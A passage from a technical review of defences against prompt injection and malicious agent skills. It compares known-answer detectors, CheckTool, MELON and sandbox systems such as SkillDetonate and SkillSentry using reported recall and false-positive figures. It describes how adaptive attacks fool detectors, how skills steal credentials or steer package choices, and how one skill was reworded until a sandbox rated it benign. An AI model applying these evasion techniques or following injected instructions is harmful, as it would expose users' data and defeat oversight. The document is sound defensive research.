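| Missed: handwritten attacks aimed at the test | 0–35% | 0% |
| Missed: optimised attacks aimed at the test | 18–93% | 0–6%, but 87% for one job |

The 87% comes from a case in which the attacker's task and the application's task were both sentiment analysis, deciding whether a text is positive or negative. When the tasks match, the attacker needs no new instruction and can change the data until the model gives the wrong answer. The equivalent in the invoice email would be a false amount or due date, which a known-answer test isn't designed to detect.

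The detection model took 1.6 seconds per query and the application's model took 15.3 seconds to do its job, so the test added about 10% to the running time. A detector with only a billion parameters took 0.7 seconds and was nearly as accurate.

These were all single-reply tasks without tools, so the results provide little evidence about agents. DataSentinel also works poorly on attacks that don't look like a change of task. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested it on queries designed to make an application reveal its hidden instructions, and DataSentinel caught 38.3% of them. Such queries often contain no explicit attempt to hijack the model.

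### Content that passes the test on purpose

An attacker can't guess the key, but the key is in the same context as the attacker's text. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this breaks the test. The detection model is supposed to follow instructions in the content, so the content can get it to give the expected answer during the test and pursue the attacker's task in the application. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or have access to the model's weights.

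Choudhary and colleagues write the chance of a miss as ε₁ + ε₂. Here ε₁ is the chance that the model ignores the injection and follows the test instruction, and ε₂ is the chance that it follows an injection written to make it output the key. DataSentinel's training makes the model more likely to follow injections, which lowers ε₁ and raises ε₂.

An attack on the version of DataSentinel released by its developers reduced its detection rate to as low as 1.5%, and to below 13% for six of the seven injected tasks. DataSentinel still caught 53.5% of attacks that injected summarisation, the task it had seen in training. The same attack texts also hijacked application models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet up to 88% of the time.

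Liu and colleagues had tested DataSentinel against a handwritten attack based on a similar idea, and it caught every case. A different version of the idea almost always evaded detection. Developers may not find the best attack on their own detector, so a low miss rate in their tests is weak evidence that no effective attack exists.

The paper's claim that DataSentinel's training made detection worse is less convincing. The untrained model missed only 5% to 12% of the new attacks, while DataSentinel missed 47% to 99%. But in this experiment the untrained model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts, far more than the 1% to 10% that Liu and colleagues measured. Because it flagged nearly everything, its low miss rate doesn't show that it was better at detecting attacks.

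Choudhary and colleagues considered three repairs and expect none of them to hold:

- The defender could train on examples of the new attack, but an attacker can express the same idea in a practically unlimited number of ways.
- Keeping the test's wording private would not hide the fact that it has a fixed answer, while a real task depends on the content. An injection could still treat the two differently.
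- Testing every slice of the content separately might isolate the injected instruction, but the number of slices grows quickly with the length of the text, and the attacker may have written an instruction that no slice exposes.

They conclude that a robust detector can't rely on a model that follows the injected instruction. Without that requirement, the detection model is just another classifier, with a classifier's weaknesses.

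### Watching for a tool call

For an agent, the more relevant reaction is an attempt to use a tool. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes a test called CheckTool, which shows a tool's output to a model on its own and checks whether the model responds with another tool call. If the model makes no call, the agent receives the output unchanged. Otherwise, the defender can reject the output or have the model remove the words that triggered the call.

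In the invoice email, the extra line might prompt a search of the shared files. CheckTool would catch the attempt and could cut the line. If the model cuts the right words, this would remove the attack without losing the rest of the invoice, including the amount and due date.

Yu and colleagues tested CheckTool on the AgentDojo benchmark with three open models. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack and how often the strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded.

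| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CheckTool | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CheckTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.86% | 53.61% | 26.45% | 2.42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.48% | 32.99% | 22.23% | 2.32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.51% | 42.27% | 29.82% | 2.11% |

CheckTool stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked, but it also halved the number of tasks completed by the agent built on Qwen3-32B, the best of the three without a defence. Yu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning led to more mistakes, because the model mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed information the agent needed. If that pattern holds for newer models, this test will prevent agents from completing more tasks as they improve. But three models are too few to be sure, and a better removal step might fix much of the problem.

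The test also can't detect an attack that changes only the details of a legitimate action. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's address and finds a planted entry with the attacker's address. The entry contains no instruction and triggers no tool call, but the payment goes to the attacker. A false bank account number in an otherwise genuine invoice would work the same way.

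### Running the step twice

A tool call during CheckTool shows what a model would do with the content alone, but the agent might ignore the injected line when it has a real task to finish. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reruns the agent's current step with the user's task hidden, and raises an alert if the agent is about to make a tool call that it also made in the rerun.

The reasoning is that a normal action depends on what the user asked for, while a hijacked one depends mostly on the injected text. If A is the agent's next action, U the user's task and history, and O the tool outputs so far, then under a successful attack

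P(A | U, O) ≈ P(A | O)

In other words, removing the user's task barely changes the probability of the action. In a normal run it should change it a lot.

At each step, MELON does the following:

1. It joins all the tool outputs so far into one text and gives this to the model with a neutral task, which is to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it. This is the masked run.
2. It adds any tool calls proposed in the masked run to a stored list, without executing them.
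3. It lets the agent propose its next tool calls as usual, with the user's task in place.
4. It turns each call into a short description. For an email, this includes only the tool and the recipients, since the wording of the message may vary between runs.
5. It compares each of the agent's calls with every call on the list, and stops the agent before it acts if any pair is too similar.

For the comparison, an embedding model φ converts each description into a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity of an agent's call c and a stored call h is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)||φ(h)|), and the threshold is 0.8. The strongest attack's success rate stayed close to 1% for every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

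In the invoice example, the masked run reads the email under a prompt that doesn't mention amounts or due dates. It finds the line about the contracts and proposes a search of the shared files, which MELON adds to its list. If the real assistant then proposes the same search, MELON stops it. If the assistant only enters the invoice in the accounts, nothing matches and the task continues, even though the email contains an injection.

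The stored list matters because an agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the masked run starts the attacker's task immediately. Without the list, the strongest attack succeeded 1.75% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 0.95% for the full method. Comparing whole replies instead of tool calls raised the success rate to 17.33%, since two runs can take the same action and describe it differently.

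Zhu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task and an attack. The attack figures below are averages over four fixed styles of injection.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.41% | 68.04% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
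| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.88% | 63.92% |

An LLM judge built on GPT-4o also protected the GPT-4o agent well, with 1.27% of attacks succeeding. But the judge halted the agent whenever it detected an injection, so the agent completed only 20.83% of its tasks under attack, compared with 58.78% with MELON and 69.08% with no defence. The main advantage of testing whether an agent obeys an injection, instead of whether one is present, is that the agent can finish more of its tasks. This matters more to a company protecting one assistant than to a marketplace.

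The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls but less than doubles the running time, because it can run in parallel with the normal step. In the tests, most of the added delay came from the embedding model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

MELON assumes that a legitimate action wouldn't happen without the user's task. This assumption is false whenever the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the content. On GPT-4o, MELON stopped nine of the 97 clean tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.28%. In one of the nine, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill included a request to transfer the total to a given account. In others, the user told the agent to do everything on a to-do list from a web page or an email.

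Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were genuine security risks, because the user had asked the agent to carry out unverified instructions. That is fair for a to-do list on a page that strangers can edit. But paying a bill is an ordinary request, and a company that wanted its agent to do this would have to make an exception or ask a person to confirm each payment. The test suits skills even less, because the masked run would often reproduce their legitimate actions along with any malicious ones.

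The team also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON across the three models. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal was a text reply, such as one persuading the user to buy something expensive, which MELON misses because it checks only tool calls. In another 15%, the agent reused information that an earlier tool call had returned, while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. The remaining cases were split equally between agents that invented information instead of looking it up and agents that called tools that didn't exist.

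All of those attacks were fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which also beat several classifiers, and reached a 76% success rate against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B. They bypassed DataSentinel too. They group the two as defences that depend on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to reach, which is the key in DataSentinel and the masked run in MELON. The masked run also resembles the known-answer test in that the content appears in both runs and may behave differently in each.

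*ROPE* (2026) proposes a different defence and tests older ones with an automated adaptive attack on AgentDojo. With the model Qwen3-235B, the attack succeeded 6.2% of the time against MELON and 33.0% against the classifier PIGuard. The MELON result is lower than the 76%, but the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. An attacker with limited means may still find MELON harder to beat than a classifier, but the 76% is the better guide to what a determined attacker can do.

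MELON also has a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't cover this problem. The guarantee applies to a version that uses n different neutral tasks and averages their similarity scores. If attacks have an expected score of μ and the alert threshold is θ, with μ above θ, the chance of missing an attack is at most exp(−2n(μ − θ)²). For n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, that is about 0.03%. But an adaptive attacker tries to push μ below θ, and the bound no longer applies if that succeeds. Doing a hundred masked runs at every step would also take far more compute than the single run used in the main experiments.

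### Beyond the next output

Known-answer detection checks only a text reply, while CheckTool and MELON check the name and arguments of a proposed tool call. This may not be enough to judge a skill with bundled code. If the skill instructs the agent to run a setup script, the call contains the same command whether the script installs a library or copies the user's passwords. None of these tests runs the script, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

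An attack may also consist of several steps that are each unremarkable. The invoice email could have the assistant collect the contracts in a folder, and a document it opens later could contain an instruction to share that folder. CheckTool examines each of these outputs separately. MELON keeps earlier outputs and proposed calls, so it can catch some sequences, but a masked run never executes its own calls and so can't show what they would lead to. MELON might stop the assistant at the search for contracts, before there was any evidence of what the attacker wanted them for. Comparing whole tasks with and without the suspect content would reveal more but take much more computation. An instruction that waits for a certain date or task may produce no suspicious output in either these tests or a full sandbox run.

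Whether a call is harmful sometimes depends on the environment it runs in. A call that saves the contracts to a folder looks the same whether the folder is private or shared with the supplier who sent the invoice.

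## Running an agent on the content in an instrumented sandbox

Detonation executes the agent's tool calls, so a skill's setup script actually runs and the sandbox records what it does. The defender has to build an environment for the agent to work in and decide which recorded actions count as harmful.

### The procedure

For the invoice email, a detonation would go like this:

1. The defender picks a test agent, which is a model together with the software that gives it tools. The best choice is the assistant that will read the real mail.
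2. The defender picks a task, here entering the amount and due date in the accounts. For a skill, it would be a job that the skill's description promises to help with.
3. The defender builds an environment with a mailbox, an accounts program, a shared folder of invented contracts and a mail server that accepts messages without delivering them.
4. The email goes into the inbox, where the assistant would normally find it.
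5. The agent works until it finishes or runs out of time.
6. The sandbox records tool calls, new processes, file changes and network traffic.
7. A policy turns the record into a verdict. One rule might be that nothing from the shared folder may go to an address outside the company.
8. The defender deletes the environment, so that nothing left behind can affect the next test.

Recording works best at two levels: the agent's tool calls and the operating system's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or send data. When the agent runs a setup script, the tool-call log may show only the command that started it, so the system calls are needed to see what the script did. When the agent sends an email, the tool call contains the recipient's address, but the operating system may record only an encrypted connection to a mail service.

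### What a verdict covers

A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and their results in one run. Since a model's output is partly random, the same set-up can produce many trajectories. They come from a probability distribution

P(τ | M, U, E, x)

where M is the agent's model and software, U is the task, E is the environment and x is the suspect content. Let V(τ) be 1 if a trajectory breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The defender wants to know p, the probability that V(τ) = 1.

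An agent can behave differently each time it runs on the same content. If it breaks the policy with probability p in each run, the chance that it never does so in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An invoice email that hijacks the assistant in 20% of runs would go undetected 80% of the time with one run, and about 11% of the time with ten. More runs also mean more false alarms. A benign email that breaks the policy in 2% of runs would trigger at least one alarm in ten runs about 18% of the time.

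Repeating the run does not help if the setting is wrong, because p is specific to one combination of M, U, E and x. An injection that never works on one model may often work on another. The format of the content also matters. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 0.2% of runs on the server's raw response. Part of that difference was unrelated to security, since 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors, mostly because the input was too long for the model.

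The result can also depend on the environment. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that review code on GitHub. A simulation based on AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked on the real service.

### How SkillDetonate follows a skill

SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues built, applies this procedure to skills. It runs an ordinary coding agent, opencode with a DeepSeek model, in a Linux container. The agent carries out the skill in a single session while SkillDetonate records system calls. SkillDetonate bases its verdict on those calls, not on the agent's opinion of the skill.

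A skill can create new instructions while it runs. In a packed skill, the real instruction file is unreadable until the agent runs a decoder, so an agent that stopped after decoding would never act on the hidden instructions. SkillDetonate therefore monitors what Ji and colleagues call the skill's closure, which is every file originally in the skill's folder plus any the skill later creates there. When the skill writes a new file of a type that normally holds instructions, such as Markdown, SkillDetonate gives the text back to the same agent to carry out as if it had been in the skill from the start.

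SkillDetonate also controls what the agent and its programs can read. A virtual filesystem, a layer between programs and the disk, answers each request to open a file in one of three ways:

- For a file in the skill's closure, it returns the real contents.
- For a file on a list of sensitive ones, such as login keys, it returns a new marker like #data1 in place of the secret.
- For anything else, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

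Taint tracking starts from the marker and follows the sensitive data through three places. The first is the network of files and processes. If a process reads a tainted file, SkillDetonate taints every file that the process writes afterwards, and any process that reads one of those files becomes tainted too. This works even if a program compresses or encrypts the data, because the method tracks reads and writes rather than the bytes themselves. The second is inside a single program, where SkillDetonate labels individual values so that it can follow a value that the program encodes and sends without saving.

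The third place is the model's context, where ordinary taint tracking can't follow the data because a language model has no fixed path from input to output. The marker makes this easier because it exists only in the sensitive file. If #data1 appears in a command the agent writes, the agent must have got it from that file.

Two rules then decide the verdict. Under the confidentiality rule, data from a sensitive file must not reach any outside address that isn't on an approved list. The integrity rule treats the skill as untrusted and lets it write only to approved folders. It also forbids installing, downloading or running a program from an untrusted source.

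Both rules depend on lists that the operator must maintain. A legitimate skill that sends a customer's key to the customer's own cloud provider would break the confidentiality rule unless the provider's address were on the approved list. Tainting everything a process writes after it reads a secret is also cautious, since some of those files may be unrelated to the secret.

### One stolen credential

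One malicious skill in Ji and colleagues' collection gets the agent to run a helper script that sends the user's Amazon Web Services credentials to an outside server. In SkillDetonate, the agent reads the skill's instructions and starts the script. The script tries to read the credentials file, which is on the sensitive list, so the virtual filesystem returns #data1 and taints the script's process.

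Suppose the script saves an encoded copy in the skill's folder and starts a second program to send it. The copy no longer contains the text "#data1", but it is tainted because a tainted process wrote it, and the program that reads it becomes tainted too. When that program contacts a server that isn't on the approved list, SkillDetonate reports a breach of the confidentiality rule, and the attacker receives only an encoded marker.

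If the skill instead had the agent itself read the file and paste the contents into a web request, the marker would pass through the model's context and appear in the agent's command. If the whole skill were packed, SkillDetonate would first return the unpacked instructions to the agent, and the same steps would follow.

### Detection results

Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's static scanner and with a general agent that they prompted for a verdict on each skill. This agent used the same software and model as SkillDetonate.

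The tests used the 622 wild skills from *MalSkillBench* and a synthetic benchmark called SkillJect. They covered each skill in its original form, with its appearance changed to disguise it, and packed. They also included VulMask, an independent evasion method that makes a payload look like an ordinary programming flaw. The table shows the share of skills that each detector flagged.

| Skills | Static scanner | Prompted agent | SkillDetonate |
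|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks, original | 64.0% | 55.3% | 98.0% |
| Benchmark attacks, disguised | 5.3% | 52.0% | 96.7% |
| Benchmark attacks, packed | 24.0% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Benchmark attacks, VulMask | 84.7% | 38.0% | 89.3% |
| Wild attacks, original | 98.6% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Wild attacks, disguised | 10.1% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Wild attacks, packed | 9.6% | 56.6% | 90.5% |
| Benign benchmark skills, original | 2% | 0% | 2% |
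| Benign benchmark skills, disguised | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Benign benchmark skills, packed | 30% | 38% | 0% |

SkillDetonate's recall on the benchmark averages 96.7% across the original, disguised and packed forms, and 94.8% when VulMask is included. The second figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, because Ji and colleagues designed both the disguises and the detector. On the wild skills, recall averaged 87.3%.

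The comparison with the prompted agent is the most useful for deciding between reading skills and running them, because both detectors used the same model. Running the skills raised average recall on the benchmark from 56.0% to 94.8%. It also avoided the prompted agent's false alarms on packed benign skills, because a harmless decoder breaks neither rule.

On wild skills in their original form, where attackers had made no extra effort to hide, the cheaper static scanner's recall was 11 points higher than SkillDetonate's. Most of SkillDetonate's misses were cases where the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out.

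The figure for skills found in the wild also leaves out some difficult ones. Ji and colleagues started with 703 skills and kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in one Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81 of the others, its recall on the 703 original skills would have been about 78%.

The false-positive rate is less certain than the recall. It averages 2%, or three false alarms in 150 tests, based on 50 benign skills tested in three forms each. All 50 came from the benchmark. Real skills may use passwords and outside services in more varied ways, and the study doesn't report how often SkillDetonate would flag them. Even with a 2% false-positive rate and 87% recall, only about three in ten alarms would be correct if one skill in a hundred were malicious.

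### What each part contributes

Ji and colleagues removed SkillDetonate's two main mechanisms one at a time and repeated the benchmark:

| Version | Recall, original | Recall, disguised | Recall, packed | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without taint tracking | 99.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Without returning new instructions | 98.0% | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

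Taint tracking barely affects recall, but without it the system raises eight times as many false alarms. Many legitimate skills read a sensitive file and also use the network. To distinguish them from skills that steal data, the sandbox needs evidence that data from the file was sent over the network. If a sandbox only listed suspicious events, whoever read the list would have to rule out many false alarms themselves.

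Returning new instructions to the agent matters almost only for packed skills, where recall falls to 30.0% without it. This effect is large, but the same team designed the packing. VulMask hides its payload in code, so it is probably weak evidence of whether the mechanism would work on packing designed by others.

### Blocking the harmful action

SkillDetonate lets the harmful action happen but makes sure there is nothing real to steal. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious agent, which is instructed to inspect a skill, create harmless dummy inputs and try safe operations such as tests and dry runs. When the agent meets a step that would read real credentials, send data out or run an unknown program from the internet, it skips the step and records the requested action and its reason for refusing.

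This changes the task U in the formula above. An agent looking for danger may behave differently from one helping a user, so the test shows less about what would happen to a victim. But the test can produce evidence of an attack that the agent never carried out.

An agent's commentary needs careful handling as evidence, because it may describe an attack that appears nowhere else. When an agent refuses to send credentials, Truong-Le and colleagues count the refusal as evidence of dangerous intent if they can trace the request to the skill's own files, but not as evidence that credentials were sent. They keep the agent's statements separate from system calls, network traffic and file changes, which show what actually ran.

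Fixed rules then combine the evidence into a score from 0 to 100. Each suspicious pattern gets a base score of 40, 70 or 100, which the system adjusts for the quality of the evidence. If e₁ is the highest adjusted score, the total is

S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (sum of the other scores) + B)

where B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent sources of evidence. A skill with patterns scoring 70 and 40 and a bonus of 5 would get 70 + 4 + 5 = 79. The small weight on the other scores stops a pile of weak signals from looking like a serious attack. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test how sensitive their results are to these numbers.

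A language model makes the final decision after reading the skill and the collected evidence. On 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, the model had an F1 of 0.70 with the skill's contents alone, 0.85 with sandbox evidence added, and 0.89 with static findings as well. The complete system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills (85%) and flagged five of the 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner in its default configuration caught 91% of the malicious skills but flagged 33 of the benign ones.

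Five out of 60 is a false-positive rate of about 8%, four times SkillDetonate's. The two systems ran on different skills, so the difference may come from the test sets.

### Testing a tool without an agent

A sandbox can also run a tool without the agent. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. The system, now called SandScope, looks for secrets that end up in text the agent will read. Even a trustworthy tool could expose a secret this way if an injected instruction led an agent to call it in a way that made it return a password.

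SandScope puts a different decoy value in each environment variable, file and tool argument, calls the tool, and searches the output for those values and some simple encodings of them. A match shows that data from a particular source reached the agent. The search can't recognise encrypted, compressed or summarised data, so finding no match proves very little.

Some tools run in WebAssembly, a format that gives a program access only to the files and settings the tester chooses and blocks the network by default. Others have to run as ordinary programs, which Tan and colleagues recommend isolating by other means. In a test with 30 small programs, half of which ran as ordinary programs, SandScope found 16 of 18 expected problems and raised no false alarms. The two it missed were in programs built to contact an attacker's server, and neither program copied a decoy value into its output.

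Real software was much harder to run. SandScope completed a basic scan of 35 out of 91 MCP projects from GitHub. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start properly, and 6 failed during a call or ran out of time. The team then made more calls to the 35 working projects, choosing tools whose names and descriptions suggested they were safe to run. This worked for 33 projects, and decoy values reached the output in 12. Not all 12 are vulnerable, since a tool that repeats its input in an error message also counts as a match.

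Leaving out the agent removes a source of randomness and the risk that an agent won't follow the instructions. But it also means SandScope can't show whether the tool's output would hijack an agent, or whether an agent would ever make the calls that leak a secret.

### SandyClaw and skills that steer package choices

The security company Permiso launched SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox for skills, on April 2, 2026, as reported in BriefGlance's *Permiso Unveils SandyClaw to Secure AI's Risky New Supply Chain* (2026). According to Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw*, a customer uploads a skill, selects a model and supplies a test prompt. A live agent then runs the skill while the sandbox records the model's actions, file access, attempts to read credentials and network traffic. Several sets of detection rules produce the verdict, and the customer gets the full record.

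SandyClaw decrypts outgoing traffic so that its rules can inspect the contents. SkillDetonate doesn't need to decrypt traffic because it tracks which process read a secret and which one opened a connection. Decryption could reveal sensitive data that isn't in any listed protected file, but Permiso, SandyClaw's developer, gives no detection or false-positive rates.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, tested SandyClaw on an unusual attack in which malicious skills make a coding agent prefer a software package that the attacker controls. If a user asks for code that downloads a web page, for example, the agent would write a program that relies on the attacker's package. No secret leaves the sandbox while the agent writes this code. The damage comes later, when someone installs the package.

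SandyClaw flagged all five test skills, each of which researchers had optimised for a different model. Three static scanners either passed the skills or rated them low risk, and only one of four tools based on language models or agents flagged them. However, SandyClaw also used GPT-4.1 in its analysis, so it isn't clear how much of its success came from running the skills. The comparison covers only malicious skills, so it doesn't show how often SandyClaw would flag a legitimate skill that recommends a package.

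The researchers then used SandyClaw's stated reasons to revise one skill. The verdict fell from "malicious" to "suspicious", and the sandbox rated the skill's behaviour during the run as benign. The revised skill still made the agent choose the attacker's package in 65.5% of coding tasks, down from 89.7% for the original attack on the same model. The test covered only one skill and an older small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but it shows a weakness in judging content by its effects. The effect has to occur during the run, and the policy has to treat it as harmful, which is difficult here because recommending packages is a normal part of a coding agent's job.

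### Emails, documents and web pages

Nearly all the evidence on detonation with an agent concerns skills. A search found no studies that measured it as a filter for emails, documents or web pages.

Email services already detonate links, but to catch password phishing rather than prompt injection. Microsoft Defender opens links while a message is on its way to the inbox (Microsoft, 2026). A separate Microsoft notice (2026) announces protection against prompt injection in email from July 2026, which detects malicious content and automatically quarantines messages when confidence in a threat is high.

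Research on detecting injections in emails and web pages has mostly focused on reading the content rather than running an agent on it. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) observes that earlier work largely treated injection as a problem of classifying text as malicious or benign. *WebSentinel* (2026) divides web page detectors into those that examine the page's text and those that examine a screenshot. The closest method to detonation for email is CheckTool, a one-step test by Yu and colleagues.

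Researchers run agents on hostile emails and web pages to test the agents rather than to detect injections. *AgentCanary* (2026) puts injections in emails, web pages, documents and calendar events inside a working environment. *LivePI* (2026) sends attack emails to a mailbox and asks an agent to check the five latest messages and reply. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), the researchers control both the victim's and the attacker's accounts, and one kind of attack counts as successful when a sensitive email arrives in the attacker's inbox.

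These benchmarks suggest that an email sandbox is technically possible. A defender could reuse much of the test setup, keeping the agent fixed and changing the email. But the benchmarks measure how well an agent resists known injections, so they can't show how often such a sandbox would flag real attacks or interrupt legitimate mail.

In the web-page experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, a defender who flagged a page only when a model obeyed the injection would have missed about 96% of the injections on plain text. The share could be quite different for an agent with tools and a more carefully written attack.

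Recall is also likely to be lower on emails than on skills. An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so the test agent will often reach the payload, but a well-trained agent should ignore an instruction planted in an email. A skill's description also suggests a suitable test task, whereas an email may not indicate what its recipient will later ask an assistant to do with it.

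## Deciding whether the content caused the harmful action

Suppose a sandbox records that the test agent opened a file of login keys while using a new skill. The skill may need a key for its advertised job, the agent may have opened the file by mistake (for instance, while searching every file in the home folder for a setting), or the skill may have told the agent to collect credentials. The log entry looks the same in all three cases. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence for deployed agents, describes the same difficulty with tool outputs in general: an action may be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or the result of outside content, so screening the content is not enough.

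Even a close reading of the log often misses the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, the best method found the step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time. The paper gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads an injected message and issues a refund. The agent made the decision one step before the refund call, even though the call looks like the cause. Asking the agent for its reasons is also unreliable because a hijacked model can invent a justification, as He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AttriGuard*.

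Both papers recommend an experiment instead. The tester changes the suspected cause, runs the agent again and checks whether the action still happens. The simplest version is a control run, which repeats the task without the suspect content.

### Four runs for each suspicion

*SkillSentry* bases its whole procedure on control runs. It first infers a capability contract from the skill's description, the user's inputs and the operator's policy. The contract lists the resources, operations and targets that the advertised task needs. For example, a skill for formatting documents may read the document it receives but may not look for login keys. Requesting a permission doesn't add it to the contract, because a skill could then give itself permission to steal.

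A language model then reads the package for behaviour that might exceed the contract. For each one it finds, it writes a test plan that names a possible trigger, the expected action and the evidence that would show the action had finished. A separate review discards any plan that the package's text or code doesn't support.

Each remaining plan gets four runs with the same task, agent and budget, from matched starting states:

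| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary environment | A | B |
| Same environment plus a decoy | C | D |

The decoy is a monitored resource that the task doesn't need, such as a fake credential. It gives hidden behaviour a chance to appear, but accessing it is not in itself a violation.

Let A, B, C and D be the sets of completed effects in the four runs. Removing every effect in B that matches one in A leaves B − A, the skill's effects in the ordinary environment. Similarly, D − C gives the skill's effects when the decoy is present, and anything in D − C but not in B − A appeared because of the decoy. An effect remains after subtraction if it occurs only with the skill, or if its target, outcome or final state differs from that in the run without the skill. If the agent opens the same key file in both A and B, the subtraction removes that effect, because the task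 or the agent's own habits explain it.

A surviving effect must then pass three more checks:

1. A tool result or a change in the environment must show that the effect was completed. Failed commands, attempts and the agent's own account don't count.
2. Something in the package must explain the effect.
3. A dual-use review checks whether the advertised task needs the effect and whether it stays within reasonable bounds. The review can downgrade a finding but can't create one.

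A single effect that passes every check makes the skill "unsafe". The verdict "no verified violation" requires all the planned tests to finish without such an effect. If a run never reaches the behaviour it was meant to test, the verdict is "unresolved", so that untested behaviour isn't counted as safe. The operator still has to decide what to do with unresolved skills.

### A cleanup helper that never asks

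The oura-briefing skill, mentioned earlier, deleted files without asking. Skill Vetter, in which an agent reads the whole package, had accepted the claim in the package that a helper would ask the user before deleting temporary files.

*SkillSentry* tested the promise by putting fake files in the folder that the helper cleans and running the task without confirming any deletion. With the skill enabled, the helper accessed two of the fake files and deleted files from the folder. Without the skill, the files were untouched. A repeat of the test gave the same result, and the script contained no confirmation check.

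The runs show that the skill caused the deletion and that its documentation was wrong, but not whether the developer intended harm. The script targeted the skill's temporary run folder and its cache, so a careless developer who forgot the check would have produced the same evidence as a malicious one. *SkillSentry* labelled the skill malicious, but a marketplace might reasonably ask the developer for a correction before treating the skill as an attack.

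The EmotionWise case is closer to the login keys question. This skill sends text to an outside service and returns emotion scores. The contract allowed that request because it is the skill's advertised job. But during the same run, the skill also read local files and credentials and completed two shell commands, and none of this happened in the control run.

### Results against scanners that read

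The developers compared *SkillSentry* with seven configurations of three scanners. The table gives the main results for four of those configurations on two benchmarks that contain both harmful and benign skills.

| Scanner | SkillTrustBench: recall | False positives | F1 | MalSkillBench: recall | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillSentry* | 96.12% | 4.15% | 96.08 | 94.74% | 2.33% | 96.43 |
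| Skill Vetter (run in OpenClaw) | 97.52% | 49.48% | 89.27 | 98.73% | 3.88% | 97.44 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 97.03% | 53.68% | 88.30 | 96.15% | 38.78% | 81.66 |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | 91.15% | 45.22% | 86.68 | 53.25% | 20.88% | 61.06 |
| Cisco, static rules | 79.13% | 30.49% | 82.41 | 44.68% | 13.08% | 56.57 |

On SkillTrustBench, three scanners found about the same share of harmful skills, but two of them also flagged around half of the benign ones. At these rates, if 1% of skills were malicious, about 19% of *SkillSentry*'s alarms would be correct, compared with less than 2% of those from Cisco's scanner with a language model.

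Running the skills brought no such advantage on MalSkillBench. Compared with running them, Skill Vetter, which only reads the skills, found more of the harmful ones and had a higher F1, with slightly more false alarms. Its false-positive rate was more than twelve times higher on SkillTrustBench than on MalSkillBench, presumably because more of SkillTrustBench's benign skills need powerful permissions. Control runs and a contract are most useful for skills that need such permissions.

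The team also tested four sets of skills that attackers had disguised. *SkillSentry* had the best F1 on each, from 86.36 to 97.55. But on one set, which used the structural disguise by Ji and colleagues, it flagged 18% of benign skills. The reported figures are consistent with nine false alarms among 50 benign skills, a small enough sample that the true rate could be much lower or higher. On another set, it missed 24% of the harmful skills.

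Skill Vetter's recall in OpenClaw fell to between 0% and 22% on the disguised sets. The prompted agent that Ji and colleagues tested also only read the skills, but disguise weakened it much less. A better reading agent might therefore have narrowed the gap considerably.

### What each check contributes

The full *SkillSentry* system flagged 3.24% of benign skills, averaged over the two mixed benchmarks. The rate rose to 10.00% without either the subtraction of control runs or the dual-use review, each removed separately, and to 34.09% without the verifier, which requires a completed effect.

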